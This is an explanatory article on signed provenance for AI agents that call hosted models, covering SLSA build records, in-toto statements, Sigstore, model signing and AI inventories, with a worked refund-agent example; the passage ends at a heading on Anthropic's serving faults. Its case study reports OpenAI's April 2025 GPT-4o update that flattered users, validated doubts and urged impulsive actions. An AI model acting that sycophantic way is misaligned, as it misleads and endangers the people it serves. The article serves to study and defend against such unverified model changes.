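# Signed provenance for AI agents that run on hosted models

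## Signed build records and the parts of an AI agent

Software provenance is information about who built a program, from which source files, and on which machines. Attacks on software suppliers made it a practical concern. SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders broke into the build platform and added malicious behaviour to each build. Producers can now publish signed records of how they built a program, and users can check those records before running it.

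The same tools work on AI agents. An AI agent is a program that sends a task to a language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching the web or editing a file, and returns the results to the model until the task is finished. Many agents consist of an *agent bundle*, a small set of files that contains instructions, tool definitions, settings, code and the name of a model to call, but not the model itself. That model is a *hosted model*, which another company runs on its own machines and the agent calls through an API. The agent's builder never holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that largely determine how the model behaves.

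Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, documents a minimal agent file with a description, a one-sentence instruction, one set of tools and the line "model: openai/gpt-4o". Suppose a developer wrote and signed a similar file in June 2024, when the name gpt-4o pointed to the version OpenAI had released that May. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the name pointed to a version dated August 2024. The developer's file would not have changed, so its signature would still have been valid, even though the agent now ran on a different version of the model.

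### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, the usual algorithm, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size, and in practice any change to the file changes the digest. When KitOps, a tool for packaging AI projects, unpacks a project, it computes the digest of each part, whether weights, prompts or code, and stops if any byte differs from the original. With MD5, an older algorithm, an attacker can craft a malicious file that has the same digest as a harmless one, so SLSA tells verifiers to accept only algorithms that resist such collisions.

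A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed the file's exact bytes. The signature alone doesn't show, for example, whether the signer made the file or judged it fit for release, so the signer and verifier have to agree on its meaning beforehand. An attestation writes the meaning out, as a signed statement that a named thing has a stated property. One key can sign any number of different statements.

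The usual format for such statements comes from in-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains. An in-toto statement has a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject lists the artifacts the statement is about, each with at least one digest. The predicate holds the claim, and the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or a vulnerability scan, so that a program can parse it. For the developer's agent, the subject would be the agent file and its digest, the predicate type would be SLSA's build record, and the predicate would name the build platform and the inputs.

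Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match subjects only by digest, and the file name is an optional label. Two sets of digests match if any one digest in them agrees, so a statement that lists both MD5 and SHA-256 is only as strong as MD5 if the verifier accepts both. Matching by digest also limits what an attestation can cover, because the developer can hash a file but not the weights on OpenAI's machines. If OpenAI published a digest for those weights, the developer could only repeat it without being able to check it.

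A statement is carried inside a signed envelope, most often in the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format. DevGuard, a software security project, describes the envelope's three fields: the payload, which is the encoded statement; the payload type, which identifies the payload's format; and one or more signatures. A verifier checks the signature before opening the statement, compares the digest in the subject with the digest of the file being verified, and then checks the predicate against the verifier's policy.

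All of these checks can succeed on a false record. A valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced the payload and that nobody has altered it since, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog for signed logs of what agents do. The signer may have written something untrue or left out a relevant fact. The envelope also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

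### Sigstore and transparency logs

Private keys can be lost or stolen, and a stolen key casts doubt on everything it ever signed. Sigstore, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, removes the need to keep one. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, the signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key to a certificate authority, Fulcio, with a token that proves an identity. The identity can be a person's email address or, for an automated build, the workflow that is running. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that binds the identity to the key. The program then signs the artifact and discards the private key.

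The digest, the signature and the certificate then go into Rekor, a transparency log, which is a public ledger that lets outsiders detect any attempt to alter or remove an old entry. Verifiers check the signature against the certificate, the certificate against Sigstore's root keys, the identity against the one they expected, and that the entry is in the log. The owner of an identity can also watch the log for signatures they didn't make. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the current version of the log returns a proof of inclusion that signers should store beside the artifact, and a separate service supplies the time of signing. The time matters because the certificate expires long before most people check the signature.

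A transparency log such as Rekor exposes tampering with signed records and secret use of a signer's identity. It doesn't show when a provider points a model name at a newer version, because nobody signs that change and the log gets no entry for it.

*Who really built that?* (2026), by engineers at the software company Red Hat, applies the whole chain to agent cards, the documents that describe an agent to other agents. An automated workflow signs the card through Sigstore and adds the source repository, the commit and the workflow that produced it. A program in the cluster where the agent runs checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry before the card becomes active. The engineers say that none of this proves that an agent has the skills its card lists. The field list that Google Cloud publishes for agent cards has entries for name, address, provider, version, skills and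 signatures but none for the model, so a change of model would not contradict the card.

A card without a signature stays in service even when the operator enforces verification, because Red Hat wants teams to be able to migrate gradually. An intruder who can overwrite a stored card can therefore presumably delete its signature to avoid the check. Red Hat's signing library, *sigstore-a2a*, comes with a warning that it is prototype code and has not had a security audit.

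### SLSA build levels

How far to trust a build record depends on how hard it would have been to forge, and SLSA grades this in levels. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year, has four levels for builds, counting the empty one:

| Level | What the build platform must do | What the record guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | Generate a record that identifies the output by digest and describes how the build ran | Honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong commit |
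| L2 | Run as a hosted service, and generate and sign the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | Also isolate each build from every other, and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Anyone can forge an L1 build record, because it doesn't have to be signed. Forging an L2 record takes a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. Forging an L3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability, which SLSA describes as beyond the abilities of most adversaries. At L3, the build platform must also list every external parameter that influenced the build, but it need only make its best effort to list the dependencies, which are the artifacts the build fetched.

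An agent bundle can reach L3 easily, because its build may only copy a few text files into a package. In Docker's *Agent Distribution*, users push agents to the registries that hold ordinary container images, where signing tools already work. An L3 record would be good evidence that the instructions in the registry match those in the builder's repository.

A SLSA build level would give no assurance about the hosted model. SLSA defines an artifact as an "immutable blob of data" and a dependency as an artifact that goes into the build. From the builder's side, a hosted model is neither, because the caller receives no blob and the agent calls the model each time it runs, perhaps months after the build ended. Even for ordinary dependencies, a package's level does not apply to its parts, so an L3 package can include L0 parts. SLSA also does not cover the quality of the code or the honesty of the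 producer. Version 1.2 added a separate track for how producers write and review source code, but tracks for dependencies and the build environment were still in development when it came out.

### Who controls which part

Kainan and Hershman describe an agent as a model, a harness (the program that runs the loop between model and tools), the tools, and the servers behind those tools. For an agent on a hosted model, control over these parts divides as follows:

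| Part | Who controls it | What the builder can put in a signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool definitions, settings | Builder | A digest |
| The agent's own code | Builder | A digest |
| The model's name | Builder chooses it; provider decides where it leads | The text of the name |
| Weights | Provider | Whatever the provider reports |
| Hidden prompts, document retrieval, safety filters | Provider | Whatever the provider reports |
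| Routing, serving software, hardware | Provider | Whatever the provider reports |

The last three rows, together with sampling settings such as the degree of randomness, make up the *serving configuration*, which is everything on the provider's side that shapes an answer. The builder can usually request some of the sampling settings, but the provider applies them. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that the service assembles this configuration anew for each request, and that providers change its layers on their own schedules, often without changing the name. A builder who pins only the weights would still miss a new filter or a rewritten hidden prompt.

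An agent defined in a Docker agent file can hand work to another agent in a registry. Docker's *Agent Configuration* lets the builder identify that second agent by its SHA-256 digest instead of a movable tag, but the same file identifies a hosted model only by name.

The gap comes from hosting, whether the hosted part is a model or a tool. Downloadable weights can be signed like any other file, and some are. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists model signing in NGC, NVIDIA's software catalogue, from July 2025. A tool that runs on someone else's server has the same weakness as a hosted model, because its operator can replace the code without changing the address.

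### Stable references and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define this difference precisely. A *resolution* r maps an identifier i to a configuration s in the set S of possible system configurations, written r(i) = s, or to ⊥ if i doesn't lead to any configuration. The result can depend on who asks, when and from where, so they write r(i; c) for the result at one observation c. A *context* C is a range of such observations, for example every request from European customers in June. The reference i is *stable* over C if r(i; c) is the same configuration s for every c in C.

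A security claim about i is *bound* if i is stable over the context in which people mean to use the claim and resolves to something other than ⊥. Otherwise, the claim is *unbound*. The second condition excludes claims about retired models. Once a provider permanently withdraws a name, every request returns ⊥, so the name is stable but nobody can use it to check an old result.

An unbound claim may still be true. The claim that a system has property P implies both that somebody evaluated a configuration and found P, and that requests through this name reach that same configuration. Careful testing supports only the first. In the June 2024 example, the build record remains bound because its subject is a digest, which still identifies the same file. But everything people learned by running the agent, such as how often it refused a dangerous request, is now unbound.

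Git, the version-control system in which programmers commonly keep source code, has several kinds of reference, which differ in how reliably they identify one version. A commit hash is a digest of the commit's content, so it always identifies the same content. A branch name moves to newer commits by design. A tag marks a fixed point, such as a release, but only by convention, since a maintainer can move or delete it. Model names resemble branches and tags. An *alias* is a name that the provider may point at newer versions, much as a branch moves. A *snapshot* is a name, usually with a date in it, that the provider describes as one fixed version, but as with a tag, users rely on the provider not to change it. Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how well OpenAI's dated names hold to one version, with poor results. A Git user can follow a tag to its commit, hash the commit, and compare the result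 with a hash from last month, whereas someone who calls a hosted model gets an answer but can't see the configuration that produced it.

The definitions don't settle how much a configuration can change before a reference becomes unstable. Stability requires the same configuration at every observation, but Ristea and Mavroudis call a reference unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations. They also count hardware as part of the configuration, so if any difference matters, a provider that spreads requests over two kinds of chip unbinds every claim about its model. If only material differences matter, somebody has to decide which ones are material, and usually only the provider can see them.

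Special hardware could supply the missing digest. A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the other software on the machine, including the operating system. As software loads into it, the hardware computes a digest of that software, called the *measurement*, and can report it, signed with a key held in the chip. Engineers also call this report an attestation or remote attestation, and SLSA warns against confusing it with the software attestations described above. In the design that Ristea and Mavroudis sketch, the provider commits to its weights and serving configuration when the environment starts, and signs each answer with a key that the report ties to that configuration. Any change then produces a different report. The verifier still has to know which measurement to expect and trust that the provider set the system up correctly. The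 design also doesn't protect against a provider that controls the entire attestation system.

### Builders, providers, resellers and verifiers

The *builder* is the person or company that writes the agent and publishes the bundle. (SLSA calls this party the "producer" and uses "builder" in its build records to mean the build platform.) The *provider* runs the model. The *verifier*, which may be a customer, an auditor, or an automatic gate like the one at Red Hat, checks a record before relying on the agent. The builder often gets access to the model through a *reseller* rather than directly from the provider. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, offers OpenAI's models, and many smaller hosts rent out access to models whose weights are public.

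A reseller makes the name even less informative, because two companies can use it for different configurations at the same time. A host may have quantised the model (stored its weights at lower precision to save memory) or given it extra instructions, or it may serve a smaller model trained to imitate the original. An evaluation of the original provides little evidence about any of these versions until someone shows that the version behaves like the original.

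Providers make most changes to hosted models without bad intent. They repair safety filters, shift load between data centres, test new versions on a fraction of their users, and apply different rules in different countries. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The model was labelled GPT-4o throughout, and users could not tell which version they had.

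A provider or reseller can also deceive users deliberately. In *model substitution*, it answers with a different model from the one it named, such as a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler possibility, the concealed update, in which a provider changes the configuration and then tunes the new one to give the old answers to the questions a verifier is likely to ask. The provider may not regard this as substitution, because it still classes the new configuration as the same model.

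If the provider gave each configuration its own identifier and published an honest list of changes, a verifier concerned only with routine change could tell when an old evaluation no longer applied. But a dishonest provider could leave a change off the list. To guard against this, the verifier needs evidence that the provider cannot fabricate. Test questions provide such evidence only while the provider fails to recognise them.

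## A build record for an agent that calls a hosted model

Suppose that a small software company sells online shops an agent that handles refund requests. When a customer asks for money back, the agent looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and either pays the refund or passes the case to an employee. It consists of:

- a system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent sends to the model with every request, which allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and sends any claim above $200 to an employee
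- three tool definitions, `find_order`, `issue_refund` and `email_customer`, each a short file that describes one tool and the values it accepts
- a container image, which packages the program that runs the loop between model and tools with the libraries it needs
- a model name, `modelco/large`, which is an alias at an invented provider, ModelCo

The software company is the builder, and a shop that wants to install the agent is the verifier. The builder keeps the prompt and tool definitions in a Git repository. An automated build on a hosted platform that meets SLSA L3 packs them into one archive, called the agent bundle, with the container image and a settings file that holds the model name.

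### The fields of the record

The build platform signs a record of the build. In shortened form, with labels in place of full web addresses and most of each digest cut off, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "refund-agent.tar", "digest": { "sha256": "8c1f..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
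      "buildType": "package-agent/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "builder/refund-agent",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "model": "modelco/large"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "builder/refund-agent@refs/heads/main",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "41d7..." } },
        { "name": "system-prompt.md", "digest": { "sha256": "b20e..." } },
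        { "name": "find_order.json", "digest": { "sha256": "77a9..." } },
        { "name": "issue_refund.json", "digest": { "sha256": "03cd..." } },
        { "name": "email_customer.json", "digest": { "sha256": "d518..." } },
        { "name": "agent-runtime-image", "digest": { "sha256": "e95a..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "examplebuilder/l3" },
      "metadata": { "finishedOn": "2026-03-02T09:14:07Z" }
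    }
  }
}
```

The `subject` holds the digest of the archive. This one digest covers the prompt, the tool definitions, the image and the settings file, because they are all inside the archive. The `predicateType` identifies the statement as an SLSA build record. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide for users of the build tool Bazel, points out that the `predicateType` still ends in "v1" under version 1.2 of the specification.

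The `buildType` identifies the template that the build followed. In SLSA's schema it should point to a readable description of the build, including what each parameter means and how to start the same build again. Here the description would include the two build steps, which are writing the value of `model` into the settings file and then packing the archive.

The `externalParameters` are values that someone outside the platform chose. SLSA treats them as untrusted even in a correctly signed record, because the platform records whatever it receives. If an attacker starts a build from their own copy of the repository, the platform will still record that copy's address correctly, and the verifier has to notice that it's the wrong one. One of SLSA's examples is the browser extension The Great Suspender, where an attacker published software that didn't come from the sources it claimed. The schema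 also has `internalParameters`, which the platform sets. A verifier doesn't need to check those because it already trusts the platform.

The `resolvedDependencies` field lists the artifacts that the build needed. The first entry shows why the schema separates them from the parameters. The builder asked for the branch `main`, which changes over time, and the platform recorded the commit that `main` pointed to at that moment. The commit already fixes the contents of the prompt and the tool definitions, but comparing their separate entries shows which of these files changed between two releases.

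The `builder` field identifies the build platform, not the software company. Its `id` represents everything the verifier has to trust in order to believe the record. Under SLSA, that includes the hardware and the people who run the service. For example, GitHub's own build machines can share one `id`, but a machine that a customer connects to GitHub may need a separate one because other people have less reason to trust it.

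The hosted model appears in this record once, as the text `modelco/large`. The platform could turn `main` into a commit because it could fetch the commit and check its hash. It can't do the same for `modelco/large`, because ModelCo offers nothing to fetch. Soto Valero (2026) writes in *Your Model Is a Dependency* that you can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it.

The builder could also list ModelCo's API address as a dependency without a digest, although that field is for artifacts needed at build time and packing the archive doesn't require the model. If the build tests the agent on a few sample refunds, the platform can save the model's answers and list their digest under `byproducts`, the schema's field for logs and similar files. Anyone with the saved answers could use the digest to verify their text, but it wouldn't identify the weights that produced them.

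The builder could also add a field such as `builder_modelVersion` containing whatever version ModelCo reported that day. SLSA allows such extensions, but verifiers must ignore any they don't recognise. Verifiers should reject external parameters they don't recognise, so it is better to record the model name as an external parameter. This goes slightly against SLSA's general advice to move settings into the source repository so that verifiers have fewer values to compare. If the builder followed that advice, the record would contain only a digest of the settings, and a shop would have to open the settings file to find out which model the agent calls.

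### Verification step by step

Before it can check any record, the shop needs a list of the build platforms it trusts, with each platform's signing key, its `id` and the highest level the shop will credit it with. The sample list in SLSA's *Build* includes a platform that claims L3 but that the verifier trusts only to L2. With the list in place, the shop's software does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the envelope against the keys in the list.
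2. It computes the digest of `refund-agent.tar` and compares the result with the subject.
3. It checks that the predicate type is SLSA's build record.
4. It looks up the signing key together with the builder `id` to find the level. The pair matters because Google's key, for example, shouldn't vouch for a build on GitHub. A pair that isn't in the list counts as L1 at best.
5. It compares the build type, the repository and the other external parameters with the values it expects, and rejects the record if it finds a parameter it doesn't know.
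6. If the shop wishes, it repeats the process for the dependencies, for instance by checking the container image's own build record.

The expected values can come from the builder, through a channel that an attacker can't easily alter, or from the source repository. A shop can also accept the first release as it is and look into any difference in later ones, which SLSA calls trust on first use. It would then learn the name `modelco/large` from the first release and get an alert if the name changed in a later one.

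SLSA sets no requirement for the dependency check, which has to stop somewhere because every compiler was built with an earlier one. A shop could follow the container image's chain through several layers of libraries, but it has no entry to follow for the model.

A registry can run these checks when the builder uploads the archive, and a shop can run them when downloading it. A monitoring service can repeat them indefinitely and publish the results. All three compare the same archive with the same record, so a monitor that checked the refund agent every hour would get the same result before and after ModelCo replaced the weights.

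### Changing one part at a time

Each part of the agent can change either after the build, by someone who edits the finished archive, or before a new build that produces a new archive and a new record. The results differ:

| Part that changes | Someone edits the finished archive | The change comes in through a new build |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Check fails: wrong digest | Check passes |
| Tool definition | Check fails: wrong digest | Check passes |
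| Model name | Check fails: wrong digest | Check fails if the shop expects the old name |
| Weights behind the name | The archive has no weights to edit | Check passes, with or without a new build |

If an intruder in the registry edits the prompt so that employees see only claims above $2,000, the archive's digest changes and no longer matches the subject. If one of the builder's own employees makes the same edit in the repository and runs the build, every step succeeds. SLSA assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but can't write to the source repository, so its standard checks cover which repository the code came from but leave the choice of commit to the builder. A shop that wants to approve every new prompt can check the prompt's digest in the record against a list of digests it has reviewed.

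The check also covers tool definitions, so it fails if someone raises the maximum amount in `issue_refund.json` inside the archive. But the definition only describes the tool. If `issue_refund` calls a payment service on another machine, that service's code can change without affecting the archive.

It matters which field the builder uses to record the model name. If someone runs the build with `model` set to `modelco/small`, the new archive has a valid signature and a matching digest, and the shop catches the change only when it compares the external parameters. SLSA lets a verifier accept a range of values, or any value, if it knows they are all safe, and a shop that did this for `model` would let the change through. Many agents also read the model name from an environment variable when they start, so whoever runs the agent can switch models without changing the archive, and the record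 will still list the old one.

Finally, suppose ModelCo points `modelco/large` at new weights. The archive, its digest, the signature and the parameters are unchanged, so all six steps succeed. But the new model may treat a parcel that arrived 31 days ago as close enough to the limit, where the old one refused. A new hidden prompt or safety filter at ModelCo could have a similar effect, and the shop's check would still pass.

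### Level 3 and rebuilding

At L3, an attacker who rents time on the same platform can't easily tamper with the refund agent's build or sign a false record. SLSA describes an L3 record as accurate and trustworthy if the verifier trusts the platform, since L3 doesn't cover a malicious insider there. For the model, the refund agent's record shows only that someone passed in the text `modelco/large`. An L1 record would contain the same text with less protection.

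The complete list of external parameters that L3 requires doesn't help either, because it covers only the build. The agent calls ModelCo's model when it runs, so ModelCo can still change how the agent behaves. SLSA's *Future directions*, in a draft for version 1.1, raised the possibility of a fourth build level that might give verifiers complete knowledge of the build's inputs. That would close a gap for ordinary libraries, but it wouldn't cover the hosted model, which isn't a build input.

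A build record lets other people repeat the build. If an independent platform gets the same digest from the same commit and image, that is good evidence that the first platform didn't tamper with the archive. But rebuilding can't detect a change to the hosted model either, because the model's weights don't affect the digest. If the builder packed the archive in March, ModelCo replaced the weights in April and the builder repeated the build in May, a reproducible build would give the same digest as in March. The new record would also have a later date, which could lead a shop to think that somebody had looked at the agent since the weights changed.

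Testing the agent during the build would catch some model changes, because the tests would use the model ModelCo was running that day, but the result could be out of date the next morning. A dedicated digest field for hosted models wouldn't solve this by itself either. VirtusLab advises engineers to treat SLSA's schema as "an exchange contract, not as evidence generation", and somebody with access to the weights would still have to supply the digest.

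### An agent that ships its weights

The builder could replace ModelCo's model with one whose weights anyone can download, and each shop could run that model on its own machines. The builder could then hash the weight files, and each shop could hash them again.

A large model usually comes as a set of files, including the weights in several pieces, settings, and a tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that also hosts SLSA, adopted a signature format for such sets in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers a list of all the files and their digests. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

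Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) implements the format. It hashes each file and writes the file's path and digest into the subject of an in-toto statement. It then signs the statement in a DSSE envelope and stores the result in the same kind of bundle that Sigstore uses for other software. To verify a model, the program checks the signature, hashes the model's files again and compares the resulting list with the signed one. The package index still classes the software as an alpha release.

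The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of technology companies that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, recommends the format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues for signing the whole list mainly because separate signatures would let the files get out of sync and leave users with many checks to run. With a list, a machine can also hash several files, or several parts of one very large file, at the same time, and users can check only the files they intend to load.

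The signing program can also combine the list into one root hash, which CoSAI suggests using to identify the model in other documents such as SLSA records. The refund agent's record could then list the model as a seventh dependency, with the root hash as its digest. The shop would have to compute the root hash by the same method, since the hash isn't the digest of any one file. The shop would also have to do the dependency check that SLSA leaves optional. If the builder put the weights inside the archive, the subject's digest would cover them too. In either case, changing the weights would make the check fail.

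An organization that verifies a model on download and loads it a month later could load files that someone has altered in between, so CoSAI recommends another check just before the software reads the weights into memory. An insider at the publisher could likewise alter a model between training and release, so CoSAI wants a signature as soon as training ends and considers another at publication worthwhile. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes a workflow in which the training job itself signs the model through Sigstore.

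Maruseac and colleagues list several things that can back a valid signature, including company certificates, self-signed certificates, bare keys and Sigstore identities. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate with any name on it, so one is useful only if the shop already knows from another source who made it. If the shop quantises the model to save memory, the digests change and the publisher's signature no longer matches, so somebody has to sign the new version and link it to the original.

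Adoption has begun with downloadable models. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with a signature in this format.

### Three kinds of claim about a model

CoSAI divides the claims that a signer can make about a model into integrity claims, provenance claims and claims about other properties. They apply to the two versions of the refund agent as follows:

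| Claim, "as attested by identity A" | Weights that the shop holds | Weights that ModelCo hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: model X has this digest | The shop recomputes the digest | The shop relies on ModelCo |
| Provenance: process P produced model X from inputs I | The shop relies on the signer, but can tie the claim to its own files | The shop relies on the signer and can't tie the claim to the model that answers |
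| Other property: model X has property P, such as a test score | The shop can repeat the test on the same weights | The shop can repeat the test, but perhaps on different weights |

The integrity of downloaded weights is the only claim the shop can check by its own calculation instead of trusting the signer's statement. For the other claims, CoSAI relies on reputation. The user decides which identities to trust, and a signer caught in a false claim loses some of that trust. The paper says that once the signature is valid, consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation". That is too strong for a test score, because a signer can make an honest mistake or choose an easy test. Elsewhere, CoSAI more carefully states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

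CoSAI also argues that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which is true for a company that downloads the files and checks them. But when a reseller hosts the model, its customers can't compare the files on its machines with the publisher's list. The reseller can verify the signature before it loads the weights, as CoSAI recommends for hosted services too, but its customers have to trust that it did.

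### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components, and it helps most when somebody discovers a flaw in one of them. Soto Valero recalls that when a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, became known in December 2021, teams with an inventory found out within hours which of their systems were affected, while others had to search their code. He argues that companies should likewise be able to look up which model each of their systems calls, at which version, and with which prompt and tools. Many can't, and he cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks in which fewer than half had a centralised AI inventory built on dedicated tools.

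CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software inventories (bills of materials), now have versions for AI. Koch (2026) reports in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that CycloneDX's ML-BOM and SPDX's AI profiles add entries for models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. An inventory can also accompany the other records. In the GitHub issue *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the user ralphbean points out that a model signature, a build record and a bill of materials can all be written as in-toto statements about one model.

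Unlike the dependency list in the refund agent's build record, an inventory has an entry for the hosted model. The entry's usefulness depends on where its contents came from. Koch describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that inventories AI systems as they run and marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, with a pointer to the evidence. For the refund agent, such a tool might mark the model's name as declared, with a pointer to the settings file, and the provider as inferred from the address that the agent contacts. It would mark the digest of the weights as unresolved, which is more useful than an empty field because it shows that the tool searched for the digest and didn't find it.

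Koch also gives a rule for what such evidence can count towards. Every source of evidence a has a profile Cap(a), the set of properties that this kind of source is able to establish. An item of evidence e claims some properties, and only those within its source's profile count:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Each claim c has a set of required properties, Req(c). The evidence for c is sufficient only if each property in Req(c) is in TrustedProps(e) for at least one passing item e that supports c, and no supporting item records a failure or an error. In the strict version, the system rejects any item that lists a property outside its source's profile.

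A shop might claim that the refund agent it runs in May is the one it tested in March. For that to be true, the bundle and the serving configuration behind the model name must both be the same. The build record and the archive's digest can establish that the bundle is the same. An inventory might show `modelco/large` in both months, but a tool that reads the name from a settings file can't establish what ModelCo was running. The claim can't be verified because there is no trusted source for the serving configuration.

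Koch's rule would stop a shop from assuming that a model is unchanged because its name is, as long as whoever writes the profiles understands what each tool can observe. Koch adds that partial knowledge of a system's dependencies is no evidence that they have stayed the same, so riskier uses should prompt a fresh check. The design is a proposal and has so far been tested only on scenarios written for that purpose, not on systems in production.

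### The proposal for SLSA agent levels

A GitHub user has proposed extending SLSA to cover agents directly. In issue 1594 of the SLSA project, razashariff, in *Proposal*, asks which model version an agent uses and whether anyone has tampered with it, and suggests four levels:

| Level | What the proposal requires |
|---|---|
| Agent L0 | Nothing; the agent comes from an unknown source |
| Agent L1 | Signed agent code and hashed tool definitions |
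| Agent L2 | An automated build with a signed build record, and tools pinned by SHA-256 |
| Agent L3 | An isolated build, SLSA L3 build records for code, tools, model and configuration, and a cryptographic identity for the agent tied to the build record |

The refund agent could reach Agent L2 with the record shown above, because the requirements up to that level don't cover the model. Agent L3 would require a build record for the model, signed by the platform that produced the weights, with the digest of the weights as its subject. The builder of an agent that uses an open-weights model could meet this requirement if the model's publisher supplied such a record. Sigstore has a separate project for generating SLSA records for models.

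The builder of the refund agent would need ModelCo's cooperation. SLSA suggests that customers of closed software can write SLSA requirements into their contracts or ask for certification by an outside auditor, and a large customer might get ModelCo to agree. The shop would then have good evidence of how ModelCo produced a particular set of weights. But it still couldn't hash the weights used to answer its customers, so it couldn't tell whether they were the ones in the record. The proposal doesn't explain how an agent on a hosted model could satisfy its top level.

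By May 2026 the project board showed razashariff's issue as "Done", with nobody assigned to it and no linked branch or pull request. In late November 2026, SLSA's *Current activities* listed work on two new tracks and none on agents, so the proposal apparently closed without changing the specification. SLSA's principles may have counted against it. Under those principles, a new track is a last resort, and users should trust a small number of platforms and then verify the many artifacts those platforms produce. The shop can trust the platform that hosts its model, but it has no artifact to verify.

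Neither of the two tracks in progress would strengthen the evidence about the refund agent's model. The draft Dependency track grades the systems through which a company brings in outside packages. At the lowest level, the system records each package's identity, and at the highest it also prevents the checks from being bypassed and records whether each package came with its own valid build record. This would strengthen the evidence about the libraries in the container image, but `modelco/large` never passes through such a system. The draft Build Environment track would use hardware measurements to detect tampering with the machines that run builds. It would cover the platform that packed the refund agent's archive, but not the servers on which ModelCo runs the model.

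## Three model changes behind unchanged agents, 2025 and 2026

ModelCo is invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of changes to hosted models that would not have appeared in a build record like the refund agent's. The changes affected different layers of the serving configuration, and only some of them would have changed a digest of the weights.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

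On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in a post covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman calls ChatGPT 'annoying'* (2025) that free users had got that version back before paying users, so for part of Tuesday two people could get different models under the label GPT-4o.

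The fault came from new post-training, the stage that adjusts how a trained base model behaves, so the weights had changed. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, its standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released it.

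About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI hadn't announced the GPT‑4o update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics. Users noticed the flattery themselves and complained on social media. On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller explanation, in which it conceded that its release notes had contained too little information.

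That explanation covers only ChatGPT and lists no API names, so the effect on agents has to be inferred. OpenAI describes `chatgpt-4o-latest` in its model documentation as an alias for whichever GPT-4o snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, and The Decoder reported on 26 April that the alias still followed ChatGPT. An agent that called this alias would therefore have received the sycophantic version, though OpenAI hasn't published the exact times the alias switched.

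The plain alias `gpt-4o` apparently didn't track ChatGPT's updates. In early 2025, an apparent OpenAI employee wrote in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality* that the alias pointed to the August 2024 snapshot.

Perhaps few agents used the exposed alias. OpenAI recommended other models for most integrations, and Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, had warned a month earlier that building on the alias was risky because it tended to change without notice. OpenAI has continued to change the model behind an alias. Its *Changelog* lists four new snapshots for a similar alias, `chat-latest`, between May and August 2026.

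If a builder had signed a build record on 17 April for an agent that called `chatgpt-4o-latest`, every check would still have passed on 26 April. If OpenAI had published an accurate digest of the weights behind the alias, that digest would have changed with the update and changed back with the rollback. A verifier who saw the old value return could have inferred that test results from before 24 April might apply again. But the digest would have stayed the same on Sunday night, when OpenAI changed only the system prompt.

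A new digest also wouldn't have shown what was wrong with the new weights. The verifier would have had to test the agent again and measure sycophancy, which OpenAI's own evaluations had not done.

### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

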